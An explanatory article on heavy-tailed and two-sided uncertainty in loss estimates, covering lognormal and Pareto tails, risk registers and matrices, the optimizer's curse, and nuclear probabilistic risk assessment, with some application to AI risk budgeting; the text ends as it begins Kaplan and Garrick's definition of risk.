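# Heavy-Tailed and Two-Sided Uncertainty in AI Risk Estimates and Safety Budgets

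## Expected loss, heavy tails and two-sided uncertainty

Expected loss is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. A hazard that has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage, and otherwise does none, has an expected loss of $10 million a year. Insurers start from this figure when they set premiums, and governments start from it when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the harm it would prevent. Firms use a rougher version when they rank hazards on a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity.

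Work on AI risk uses the same arithmetic. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, calculates expected loss as the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, times the average severity of that harm. If one session in 10,000 fails, one failure in 100 does harm, and the harm costs $1 million on average, the expected loss is $1 per session, which doesn't show how large the rare losses are.

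Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme ones make up most of the total. A single estimate of expected loss is then a poor guide, because decades of records may contain none of the extreme losses. It is also a poor guide when it could be too high or too low by very unequal amounts, which is two-sided uncertainty. AI has a short record of losses and may well have both problems. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the worst outcomes.

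### Mean, median, most likely value and quantile

Expected loss is a mean, but people who give a single estimate often have another quantity in mind, such as the median, the mode or a quantile. The loss is as likely to be above the median as below it. The mode is the most likely value. A quantile is the value that the loss stays below with a stated probability, so only one loss in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile. For the $1 billion hazard above, the median, the mode and even the 95th percentile of the annual loss are all zero.

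On a symmetrical bell curve, the mean, median and mode are equal, so it doesn't matter which one an engineer's estimate refers to. Loss distributions are seldom symmetrical, because losses cannot fall below zero but have no comparable upper limit. This produces a long right tail, which pulls the mean above the median and mode.

Suppose the cost of repairing the damage after a serious incident follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. This distribution suits costs that are the product of several factors. Its two parameters here are a median of $10 million and a standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, of 1.5, so about two-thirds of repairs cost between $2.2 million and $45 million.

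| Quantity | Formula | Repair cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | median × e^(−σ²) | about $1 million |
| Median | | $10 million |
| Mean (expected loss) | median × e^(σ²/2) | about $31 million |
| 95th percentile | median × e^(1.645σ) | about $118 million |

All four figures are correct answers to what a repair costs, and the largest is more than a hundred times the smallest. The mean matters most for a budget because the expected total is the sum of the means. A hundred repairs have an expected cost of $3.1 billion, but a manager who sets aside the median for each has only $1 billion. Yet 77% of repairs cost less than the mean, so experience will mostly seem to support the manager's lower budget. The most expensive 5% of repairs account for 44% of the expected total and average about $270 million each. Bank regulators would call this average the expected shortfall at 95%.

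Gaps of this size between the mean and the median occur in real data. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) tabulated losses from Advisen, a commercial database of cyber incidents, in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*. The 768 malicious data breaches had a median loss of $0.5 million and a mean of $21 million, and the mean exceeded the median in all fourteen categories of incident. A lognormal distribution would need a σ of about 2.7 to produce the gap for malicious breaches, so the 1.5 in the repair example is not extreme. However, under 3% of the incidents in the database had usable figures, so the averages may not hold for breaches in general.

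### Heavy tails

A loss distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large losses falls more slowly than it would under an exponential distribution. Under an exponential distribution, doubling a loss threshold squares the probability of exceeding it, so if 1% of losses exceed $50 million, 0.01% exceed $100 million.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who noticed that a fifth of Italy's population owned four-fifths of its land. The probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x is

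P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss that the distribution covers and α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, wherever one starts. With α = 3 that is a division by 8. With α = 1.1 it is a division by only 2.1, so if 1% of losses exceed $50 million, 0.47% exceed $100 million and 0.22% exceed $200 million. The smaller the exponent, the heavier the tail.

When α exceeds 1, the mean is αm/(α−1), a formula that the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives along with its limits. The mean grows without bound as α falls towards 1, and is infinite when α is 1 or below. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or below. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derived that the largest fraction q of losses contributes a share q^((α−1)/α) of the expected total.

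| Tail exponent α | Median (multiples of m) | Mean (multiples of m) | Losses that fall below the mean | Share of expected total from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | 81% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 93% | 66% |

The median rises by half from the top row to the bottom, while the mean rises more than sevenfold. Ordinary losses look much the same in all four cases, so a record of them is of little use for estimating the mean.

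A firm with 50 past losses and a true α of 1.1 has a 60% chance of having had none from the largest 1% of the distribution, which accounts for two-thirds of the expected total. In that case, its average recorded loss will fall far short of the true mean. Over a great many such firms the errors would cancel, because a few firms would have suffered a gigantic loss and would have averages that are much too high. But most averages would be too low, and each firm has only its own record to estimate from.

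Collecting more data improves the estimate slowly. In the actuarial paper *Yep, We're Skewed*, Fleming (2021) simulated lognormal losses whose standard deviation was ten times their mean (in the repair example it is about three times). The most likely average of 500 claims was 85% of the true mean, although many actuaries would consider 500 similar claims a fairly large database. With 10,000 claims, it was still 96%. Averages can converge far more slowly when losses have Pareto tails. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb calculated how many observations would make an average as stable as 30 observations do under a normal distribution. For a one-sided distribution, the answer is 737 if the tail exponent is 1.5 and about 1.9 million if it is 1.25.

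Taleb advises estimating α from all the losses and computing the mean from the formula, because the exponent carries information about losses larger than any in the sample. This method assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data, and it requires a reliable estimate of α. Peters and colleagues got widely different exponents from the same cyber loss data when they changed the estimation method.

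The lognormal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but less severely. Its tail eventually drops faster than any Pareto tail, and its mean is always finite. But *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* points out that a lognormal with a large σ behaves much like the very heavy-tailed distributions.

### Two-sided uncertainty

People often express the uncertainty in a loss estimate as plus or minus a percentage. An estimate of "$10 million, plus or minus 30%" gives a range of $7 million to $13 million and suggests that errors in the two directions cancel out. But if the true cost has an 80% chance of being $10 million, a 10% chance of being a third lower ($6.7 million) and a 10% chance of being ten times the estimate ($100 million), the mean is $18.7 million. The low case takes $0.3 million off the central estimate, and the high case adds $9 million.

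That estimate needs separate figures for how far the true value could fall below it and how far above. A symmetrical percentage can't describe both, since plus or minus 30% excludes the $100 million and plus or minus 900% includes costs below zero. Ratios work better for many quantities. "Within a factor of three" of $10 million means $3.3 million to $30 million, and a lognormal distribution is symmetrical in this sense. But a single ratio doesn't work here either, because the true value may be 1.5 times smaller or 10 times larger.

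Cost engineers already use ranges that extend further above an estimate than below it. In CanadaBuys' *Cost Estimate Classification Matrix for the Process Industries* (2021), the earliest class of estimate covers projects that are at most 2% defined. The low end of its range is typically 20% to 50% below the estimate, and the high end is 30% to 100% above. In *Cost Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, gives a range for the size of a software job, whose true effect on cost may be anywhere from 76% to 140% of the estimate.

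Uncertainty is two-sided when an outcome could be either a gain or a loss. A repair always costs money, even if the amount is uncertain, but an AI system might save a hospital money or lead to a lawsuit against it. NIST allows for this by noting that the impacts of AI can be positive, negative or both. An analyst of such a system has to estimate gains as well as losses and should report them separately, since a net figure near zero could describe a harmless system or one that does great good to some people and great harm to others.

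### From three numbers to a distribution

Experts rarely supply a whole distribution. They can usually give a low, a central and a high value, and the result then depends on what the analyst takes the three to mean. A popular rule comes from PERT, a planning technique that the US Navy adopted in the late 1950s. It treats them as the minimum a, the most likely value m (no longer the smallest loss, as in the Pareto formula) and the maximum b, and puts the mean at

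mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* gives cost estimates for an uncrewed aircraft with seven components. Experts estimated that the software for each aircraft would cost at least $32.3 million, most likely $35.5 million and at most $52.5 million. The PERT mean of these estimates is $37.8 million. GAO itself used a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value, then falls in a straight line to the maximum. Its mean is the plain average of the three numbers, $40.1 million. Both means use the same expert estimates, so the $2.3 million difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of distribution.

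GAO combined the seven components using a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random cost for each component from its distribution, adds up the seven costs, and repeats this thousands of times. The totals approximate the distribution of the overall cost, from which an analyst can read off the mean or any quantile. For 32 aircraft, the components' most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion, but in the simulation the chance of staying within that sum was only about 15%. The median total was $2.61 billion, and an 80% chance of staying within budget would have required $2.79 billion.

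Simulation cannot correct bad inputs. If a shortage of engineers would push up several costs at once but the program draws those costs independently, the simulation will understate how much the total can vary. A simulation is also a sample, so Fleming's 4% shortfall at 10,000 claims applies equally to 10,000 simulated draws.

For heavy-tailed losses, the main problem with PERT is its fixed upper bound, b, because it assigns zero probability to any higher cost. Experts tend to set that bound too low. GAO notes that their ranges have covered only 60% to 85% of the possible outcomes. Suppose an engineer knows the true cost distribution for the $10 million repair and offers its 5th percentile ($0.85 million) as the low value, its mode ($1.05 million) as the most likely and its 95th percentile ($118 million) as the high. PERT then gives a mean of $20.5 million, a third below the true $31 million,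 and rules out any cost above $118 million.

The same low and high values give the right answer if the analyst reads them as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution. The median, in millions of dollars, is then the square root of their product, √(0.85 × 118) ≈ 10. The log standard deviation is ln(118/0.85)/3.29 ≈ 1.5, where 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution. These give a mean of $31 million. The answer is right only because the costs really are lognormal, which nobody can be sure of in practice, but the method does at least allow for a repair that costs $300 million. An expert should therefore know, before answering, whether "high" means the worst possible case or the 95th percentile.

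### Variation between events and lack of knowledge

The spread in the repair example could have two origins. Repair costs may vary widely around a known average, or all repairs may cost about the same amount, which nobody yet knows. The US Environmental Protection Agency tells its risk assessors to distinguish the two. EPA (2025) describes variability as real differences across individuals, places or time, and uncertainty as a lack of precise knowledge. Research can narrow uncertainty, but according to EPA's *Uncertainty and Variability*, variability can only be better characterized, not reduced.

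Whether the spread reflects variation between repairs or lack of knowledge makes no difference to the odds for one repair, but it matters enormously for a thousand. If the spread is all variation and the repairs are independent, cheap and expensive ones offset each other, and the total comes to about $31 billion with a standard deviation of less than $3 billion, which an insurer could manage. If the spread is all lack of knowledge, either every repair is cheap or every repair is expensive. The expected total is still $31 billion, but the 90% range runs from $0.85 billion to $118 billion, and adding more repairs to the pool doesn't narrow it. Most real estimates mix the two, and for a new technology the part due to lack of knowledge is likely to be large.

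Uncertainty about the tail exponent α also raises the expected loss, because the effects of overestimating and underestimating it don't cancel. Suppose an analyst's best guess for α is 1.5, but it is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. The mean loss is 3 times the smallest loss at 1.5, but 6 times at 1.2 and 2.25 times at 1.8, which average 4.1. Uncertainty of 0.3 in either direction thus raises the expected loss by more than a third, and any probability of an exponent of 1 or below makes it infinite. Taleb and Douady proved the corresponding result for the concentration of losses. At 1.5 the largest 1% of losses carry 22% of the expected total, while the shares at 1.2 and 1.8 average 30%.

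In *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012), Taleb showed that when several exponents are possible, the lowest one, rather than their average, governs the far tail. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, a loss at least 1,000 times the minimum is four times as likely as it would be at 1.5, and 98% of that probability comes from the 1.2 case.

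## Risk registers and the score of probability times impact

Many organisations record their estimates of possible losses in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. A row usually lists the risk's name, owner, probability, impact and planned safeguards. Multiplying probability by impact gives a score, and managers tend to spend first on the risks with the highest scores.

Suppose a software firm has three risks in its register.

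| Risk | Probability per year | Impact | Expected annual loss | Standard deviation of annual loss | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | 50% | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 99.9% |
| Data breach | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $10 million | 9.6% |
| Faulty update that disables customers' computers | 0.01% | $10 billion | $1 million | $100 million | 0.1% |

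The three risks have identical scores, but the firm could pay for outages out of revenue. A breach would require insurance or a large reserve, and a faulty update would bankrupt almost any company.

The scores also differ in how well anyone can check them. After ten years the firm will have a fair idea of how often outages happen, but it will almost certainly have had no faulty update. Ten years without one has a probability of 99.9% if the annual chance is 0.01%, and 99.0% if the annual chance is ten times higher. The firm therefore can't use its own record to tell whether its expected loss is $1 million a year or $10 million.

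### When the product is right

Probability times impact equals the expected loss if the impact is the mean loss over all the ways the event could happen. People often enter the most likely impact instead. For the earlier repair, with a median cost of $10 million and a 10% annual chance, entering the most likely cost would give a score of $0.1 million instead of $3.1 million.

Two correct means can still give a wrong product if the probability and the impact depend on the same unknown fact. Let P be the annual probability of an event and I its mean impact if it happens, and suppose the analyst is unsure of both. Then

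E[PI] = E[P]E[I] + Cov(P, I)

where E stands for the mean over everything the analyst considers possible. The covariance, Cov(P, I), is the mean of (P − E[P])(I − E[I]). It is positive if P and I tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a skilled criminal group is targeting it. If so, the annual probability of a successful attack is 9% and the mean impact is $90 million. If not, they are 1% and $10 million. The averages are 5% and $50 million, which give a score of $2.5 million. But the expected loss is half of $8.1 million plus half of $0.1 million, or $4.1 million. The score is $1.6 million too low because it omits the covariance between probability and impact. If the higher probability went with the lower impact (9% with $10 million, 1% with $90 million), the averages and the score would stay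 the same, but the expected loss would be only $0.9 million.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, raised this objection to a formula that scores terrorism risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. They argued that the formula omits correlations among its terms, which can reverse its rankings. The software firm could make the same mistake if it also faced a risk with a known 6% chance of costing $50 million. That risk's expected loss is $3 million, so it would rank above the criminal attack, which scores $2.5 million but has a true expected loss of $4.1 million. Brown and Cox added that an estimate of an attacker's intentions can become wrong if the attacker learns of it and strikes elsewhere.

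The firm can avoid the covariance problem by asking experts how much a successful attack would cost on average. Nine out of ten successful attacks would come from the skilled group, so the average is $82 million, and a 5% chance of losing that much gives an expected loss of $4.1 million. Experts should give a figure near $82 million if they imagine that an attack has already succeeded and consider who probably carried it out, but they will give $50 million if they average over the two kinds of attacker.

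Many registers replace probabilities and dollars with scores, often from 1 to 5. These scales are ordinal, so only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, pointed out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet the same operation seems plausible once the words have numbers attached. One of his examples is failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies a severity rank from 1 to 10 by ranks for other factors, including how easily staff can detect the failure. A good detection rank can greatly lower the result even though the hazard is just as severe.

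Multiplying ranks can also push rare disasters down the list. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), each likelihood band covers probabilities about five times higher than the band before, and the bands for deaths rise at about the same rate. A 2% chance of 100 deaths scores 3 for both likelihood and deaths. A 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths. Both have an expected toll of two deaths, but the products of their scores are 9 and 5. Adding the scores gives 6 for both, because the scores are roughly logarithmic and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The UK government plots the two scores on a grid instead of multiplying or adding them.

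### Cox's results on risk matrices

That grid is a risk matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* suggests dividing each axis into three to eight bands. The designer then gives each cell a priority, usually a colour from green to red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

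A matrix with two bands on each axis shows why the fraction is so small. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a division at 0.5, and hazards are spread evenly across the grid. The top right cell is red, the bottom left is green and the other two are yellow. The matrix can't rank two hazards of the same colour, because they get the same priority. A yellow hazard can also be worse than a red one. For example, a yellow hazard with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 scores 0.43, while a red hazard with 0.55 for both scores 0.30. Only pairs with one red and one green hazard are certain to be ranked correctly, and they make up one in eight of all pairs.

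More cells don't remove the difficulty. Hazards with the same product of probability and severity lie on a curve that slopes downwards, whereas the edges of cells are horizontal and vertical, so some cells must contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Cox asked what a matrix could still guarantee. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, sets out his three conditions:

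- Every red hazard must be a larger risk than every green one.
- A small rise in probability and severity must not turn a hazard from green to red without an intermediate colour.
- Equal risks must get equal colours, as far as a grid allows this for red and green.

With three colours and three bands on each axis, only one colouring meets all three requirements. The row for the lowest probability and the column for the lowest severity are green, the cell for the highest probability and severity is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

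This is awkward for heavy-tailed losses because a hazard in the lowest probability band is green however severe it is, so the faulty update could never get a higher priority. The lowest band is always green because it extends down to a probability of zero, where even the worst loss on the scale adds nothing to the expected total.

Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when hazards' frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones rare. For example, suppose every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75 on the two-band grid. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is green, and its risk is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.10 is yellow because its severity is in the upper band, but its risk is only 0.065. Every yellow hazard in this example has a lower risk than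 every green one, so the matrix ranks all of those pairs in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

Krisper retells a more concrete example of Cox's, which uses the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882C. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, "frequent". The one-ounce spill is rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, and the ten-pound spill is rated a high risk because its severity is marginal or critical. But the small spills add up to 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one. The top frequency category has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. This comparison assumes that damage is proportional to the amount of fuel. The matrix would rank the machines correctly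 if one ten-pound spill did more damage than 840 one-ounce spills, for example because only the large one reached a river.

### A test on infections from blood transfusions

Cox's proofs show that bad rankings are possible but don't show how often they occur. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for bad rankings in data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They expected probability and impact to be negatively correlated in these data, and thought this was normal elsewhere too, because safety work has already made the worst hazards rare.

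They took the frequency of each infection from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996, mostly on blood donors. HIV had a frequency of one in a million and Epstein-Barr virus nine in ten. They judged severity using criteria from the UK's National Health Service and gave it values from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the −1 that a perfectly reversed order would give. They then placed the infections in a matrix with logarithmic bands and compared the matrix's colours with frequency times severity.

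The matrix ranked the twelve real hazards better than Cox's theory might suggest. Epstein-Barr virus, in the medium category, had a calculated risk of 90, higher than any infection in the low category. However, risks within the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, so hazards that differed a thousandfold had the same colour. Ranking errors appeared only after Vatanpour and colleagues added four artificial hazards, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these fell in the medium category, although their calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were lower than the 3 for TT virus, a real infection in the low category.

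This is weak evidence in either direction. There were only twelve infections, none of them fell into the two highest risk categories, and the severity values were judgements that could have been ten times higher or lower. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that the flaw is real but had limited practical effect in this case. They advised keeping matrices, which can help staff have a useful discussion about what could go wrong, but not making decisions by colour alone.

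Others defend matrices on similar grounds. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepted Cox's list of faults but considered matrices very effective for getting timely results from a workshop. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for companies trying to build AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. They "strongly recommended" three, including risk matrices, because a matrix lets a company compare risks and set priorities. They warned that the ten techniques together would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

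Krisper would replace risk matrices with numerical ranges. A group that agrees a hazard belongs in the 1–5% band has already given a range, and writing "1% to 5%" takes no more effort than writing "3". The choice matters more for a budget than for a workshop, because total losses can be calculated from ranges but not from the colours of matrix cells.

### The optimizer's curse

A firm that acts only on the highest estimates in its risk register can overestimate its savings, even if its estimates are unbiased. Suppose it has 100 risks, each with a true expected loss of $1 million a year, and the analysts' errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.3 million. Although the total for the register will be about right, the ten highest estimates will average about $1.5 million, because those risks have the largest upward errors. If the firm eliminates them,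 its managers will expect to save about $15 million a year but will save $10 million on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved the general result that when a decision is based on estimated values, the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the simulated figures but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because errors seldom change which option ranks first when the options differ greatly.

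The bias is much larger when estimates may be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. If the errors in the 100 estimates are lognormal with a σ of 1, and still correct on average, the top ten will average almost $4 million against a true value of $1 million. The rows that the firm leaves unfunded have the opposite bias, because underestimated risks collect there. This could leave the firm with no safeguard against a ruinous loss, whereas an overestimate near the top wastes some money.

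Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before making it. In the simplest version, with bell curves throughout,

adjusted estimate = m + k(estimate − m), with k = s²/(s² + e²)

where m is the average risk in the register, s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. If the average is $1 million and s and e are both $0.3 million, k is one half and an estimate of $1.6 million becomes $1.3 million. In the example with 100 equal risks, s is zero and every estimate returns to $1 million. A firm has to guess s and e, and the formula is unsafe for heavy-tailed risks. If a few true losses really are enormous and the errors are modest, a very large estimate is probably mostly correct and should move very little.

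### Ranges, logarithmic scales and exceedance curves

A firm that keeps its risk matrix can improve it by using logarithmic scales, which Vatanpour and colleagues trace to a 2012 proposal by the risk analyst E. S. Levine. On such scales, hazards with equal expected losses lie on straight diagonals instead of curves. If each band on both axes is five times the one before, and a hazard's total is the sum of its probability and impact scores, then hazards whose totals differ by at least two are always ranked in the right order. Hazards with totals of 6 and 7 may still be ranked in the wrong order. The guarantee also fails for the open-ended bands at the top and bottom of most scales, because an event that kills 1,100 people would get the same impact score as one that kills 500,000.

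A more thorough fix is to enter a range for every impact. Suppose the software firm's experts give 90% ranges of $1 million to $4 million for an outage, $20 million to $500 million for a breach and $1 billion to $100 billion for a faulty update. If all three impacts are lognormal, the single figures in the original table are their medians. Their means are higher, so the expected annual losses rise from $1 million each to $1.1 million, $1.6 million and $2.7 million, and the total rises from $3 million to $5.4 million.

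The probability of a faulty update is surely uncertain too. A lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 0.001% to 0.1% has a median of 0.01% but a mean of 0.027%. If that uncertainty is independent of the impact, the expected loss from faulty updates becomes $7.1 million a year, seven times the original score, although neither central estimate has changed.

An expected total still doesn't show how the losses are spread, so Krisper recommends a Monte Carlo simulation and an exceedance curve. The curve's height at any amount is the share of simulated years in which the total loss exceeds that amount, and the area under the curve equals the expected annual loss. With only three independent risks, the curve can be calculated directly. The table keeps the original probabilities and changes only the impacts.

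| Annual loss above | Probability with single impacts | Probability with ranges |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50.5% | 48% |
| $10 million | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| $200 million | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| $20 billion | 0% | 0.003% |

Managers can compare the curve with the losses they are willing to risk. If they accept at most a 0.1% chance of losing more than $200 million in a year, the firm meets that limit when each risk has a single impact but exceeds it when impacts are ranges, mainly because a bad data breach could cost several times its median. The simulation must also cover enough years to include rare events. In 10,000 simulated years, there is a 37% chance that no faulty update occurs, and the curve would then end at far too small a loss.

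A risk register needs separate rows for gains and harms. Suppose an AI system will save a hospital $3 million a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $200 million in harm to patients. A single row for the net effect would show an expected gain of $1 million a year, and the hospital might drop the system from its register. With two rows, the harm stays on the register, and the hospital can record a narrow range for the savings and a wide one for the harm.

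### The UK register and the EU code

The UK published its current National Risk Register in July 2026. The register places 95 risks on a matrix with five bands for likelihood and five for impact, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. That suits emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds to prepare, but multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't give the expected loss, because the scenario leaves out both milder versions of the event and the far tail.

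The likelihood scores also refer to different periods, with two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks and five years for everything else. A 10% chance therefore gets the same score whether it is over two years (about 5% a year) or five years (about 2% a year).

The 2025 edition gave each risk a small matrix, on which lines extending from the plotted dot showed the uncertainty. Officials based these lines on confidence ratings, which reflected the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that might change the result. The main matrix, which showed all the risks together, had no lines. In the 2026 edition, the guide's main matrix puts a mass digital outage in a single cell, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a "significant" impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the full range as 1%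 to over 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact. On the 2025 scale for economic cost, moderate means hundreds of millions of pounds and catastrophic means tens of billions. The expected cost could therefore range from about £1 million (1% of £100 million) to at least £2.5 billion (25% of £10 billion).

AI is not a separate entry on this matrix. The UK government classes it as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over years, and assesses it by a different method. However, the officials responsible for each acute risk must consider how AI could make that risk worse. According to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps another register that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

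The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms. Developers may give the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, in words, numbers or both. A verbal score such as "moderate" and a matrix with ranges for probability and for damage in euros are both acceptable, but only the ranges would let a regulator calculate an expected loss or compare two companies' estimates of the same harm.

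## Nuclear reactors and accidents that have not yet happened

A firm that has never released a disastrous software update can't tell from its own record how likely one is. American nuclear regulators had the same problem in the 1970s, when about 50 commercial reactors were running and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an unprecedented accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough for engineers to count, such as a stuck valve or a generator that won't start.

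### Event trees and fault trees

An assessment begins with an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep cooling the fuel or it will melt. An event tree shows what could happen next, with a branch at each safeguard for whether it works or fails. A fault tree traces a safeguard's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused it. The probabilities of rare faults roughly add up if any one of them is enough to cause the failure, while those of independent faults multiply if all of them must occur together.

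Suppose a plant loses grid power once every ten years and has two backup diesel generators, either of which can run the pumps. Each fails 1% of the time, 0.7% because of its starter and 0.3% because of its fuel supply. The chance that both fail is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. Engineers then have an 80% chance of restoring power before the fuel melts. If it does melt, the containment building has a 10% chance of failing and letting radioactive material escape.

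Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the room they share. Each generator still fails 1% of the time, so its maintenance record looks the same as before. But the chance that both fail is now 0.1% from the flood plus about 0.9% × 0.9% from separate faults. The total is about 0.108%, roughly 11 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

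| Outcome | Cost | Frequency per year, independent failures | Expected annual loss | Frequency per year, shared cause | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generator runs | $1 million | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| Both fail, power returns in time | $50 million | 1 in 125,000 | $400 | 1 in 11,600 | $4,300 |
| Fuel melts, containment holds | $5 billion | 1 in 560,000 | $9,000 | 1 in 51,000 | $97,000 |
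| Fuel melts, containment fails | $200 billion | 1 in 5 million | $40,000 | 1 in 460,000 | $432,000 |

The shared cause raises the total expected loss from about $149,000 a year to $634,000. It also changes which upgrades are worth paying for. A third generator would make a total loss of backup power 100 times less likely if failures were independent, but only 7% less likely if the flood would disable that generator too. In that case, the plant should move a generator to higher ground instead.

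In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was a shared cause of safety system failures for two reactors. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to a seal. The fire burned for seven hours and disabled the safety systems by damaging cables, but neither reactor melted down.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

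The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full assessment of this kind in the same year, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work. His team traced thousands of accident paths, then calculated the health effects for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

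The team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The most likely melt would do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The team put the annual probability at about one in 100,000 for an accident causing $150 million of damage, one in a million for $1 billion, and one in a billion for $14 billion, the largest amount it predicted. These figures imply a tail exponent of 1.2 between $150 million and $1 billion, but 2.6 between $1 billion and $14 billion. The tail becomes thinner as losses grow, so the largest disasters add very little to the expected loss.

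The team judged that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by up to a factor of five. Its property damage estimates could be too high by up to a factor of five, but too low by only up to a factor of two.

The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated", because data on many failures were sparse, Rasmussen's team had no adequate way to quantify failures with shared causes, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded.

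Other errors made the estimate too high. The team had used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and had not accounted for the ability of staff to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which errors were larger, so they could not say whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. But Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst almost four times too low, though it also judged the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

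### Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves

The dispute over WASH-1400 was largely about how sure anyone could be of its curves. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition of risk that includes this doubt. They began with three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

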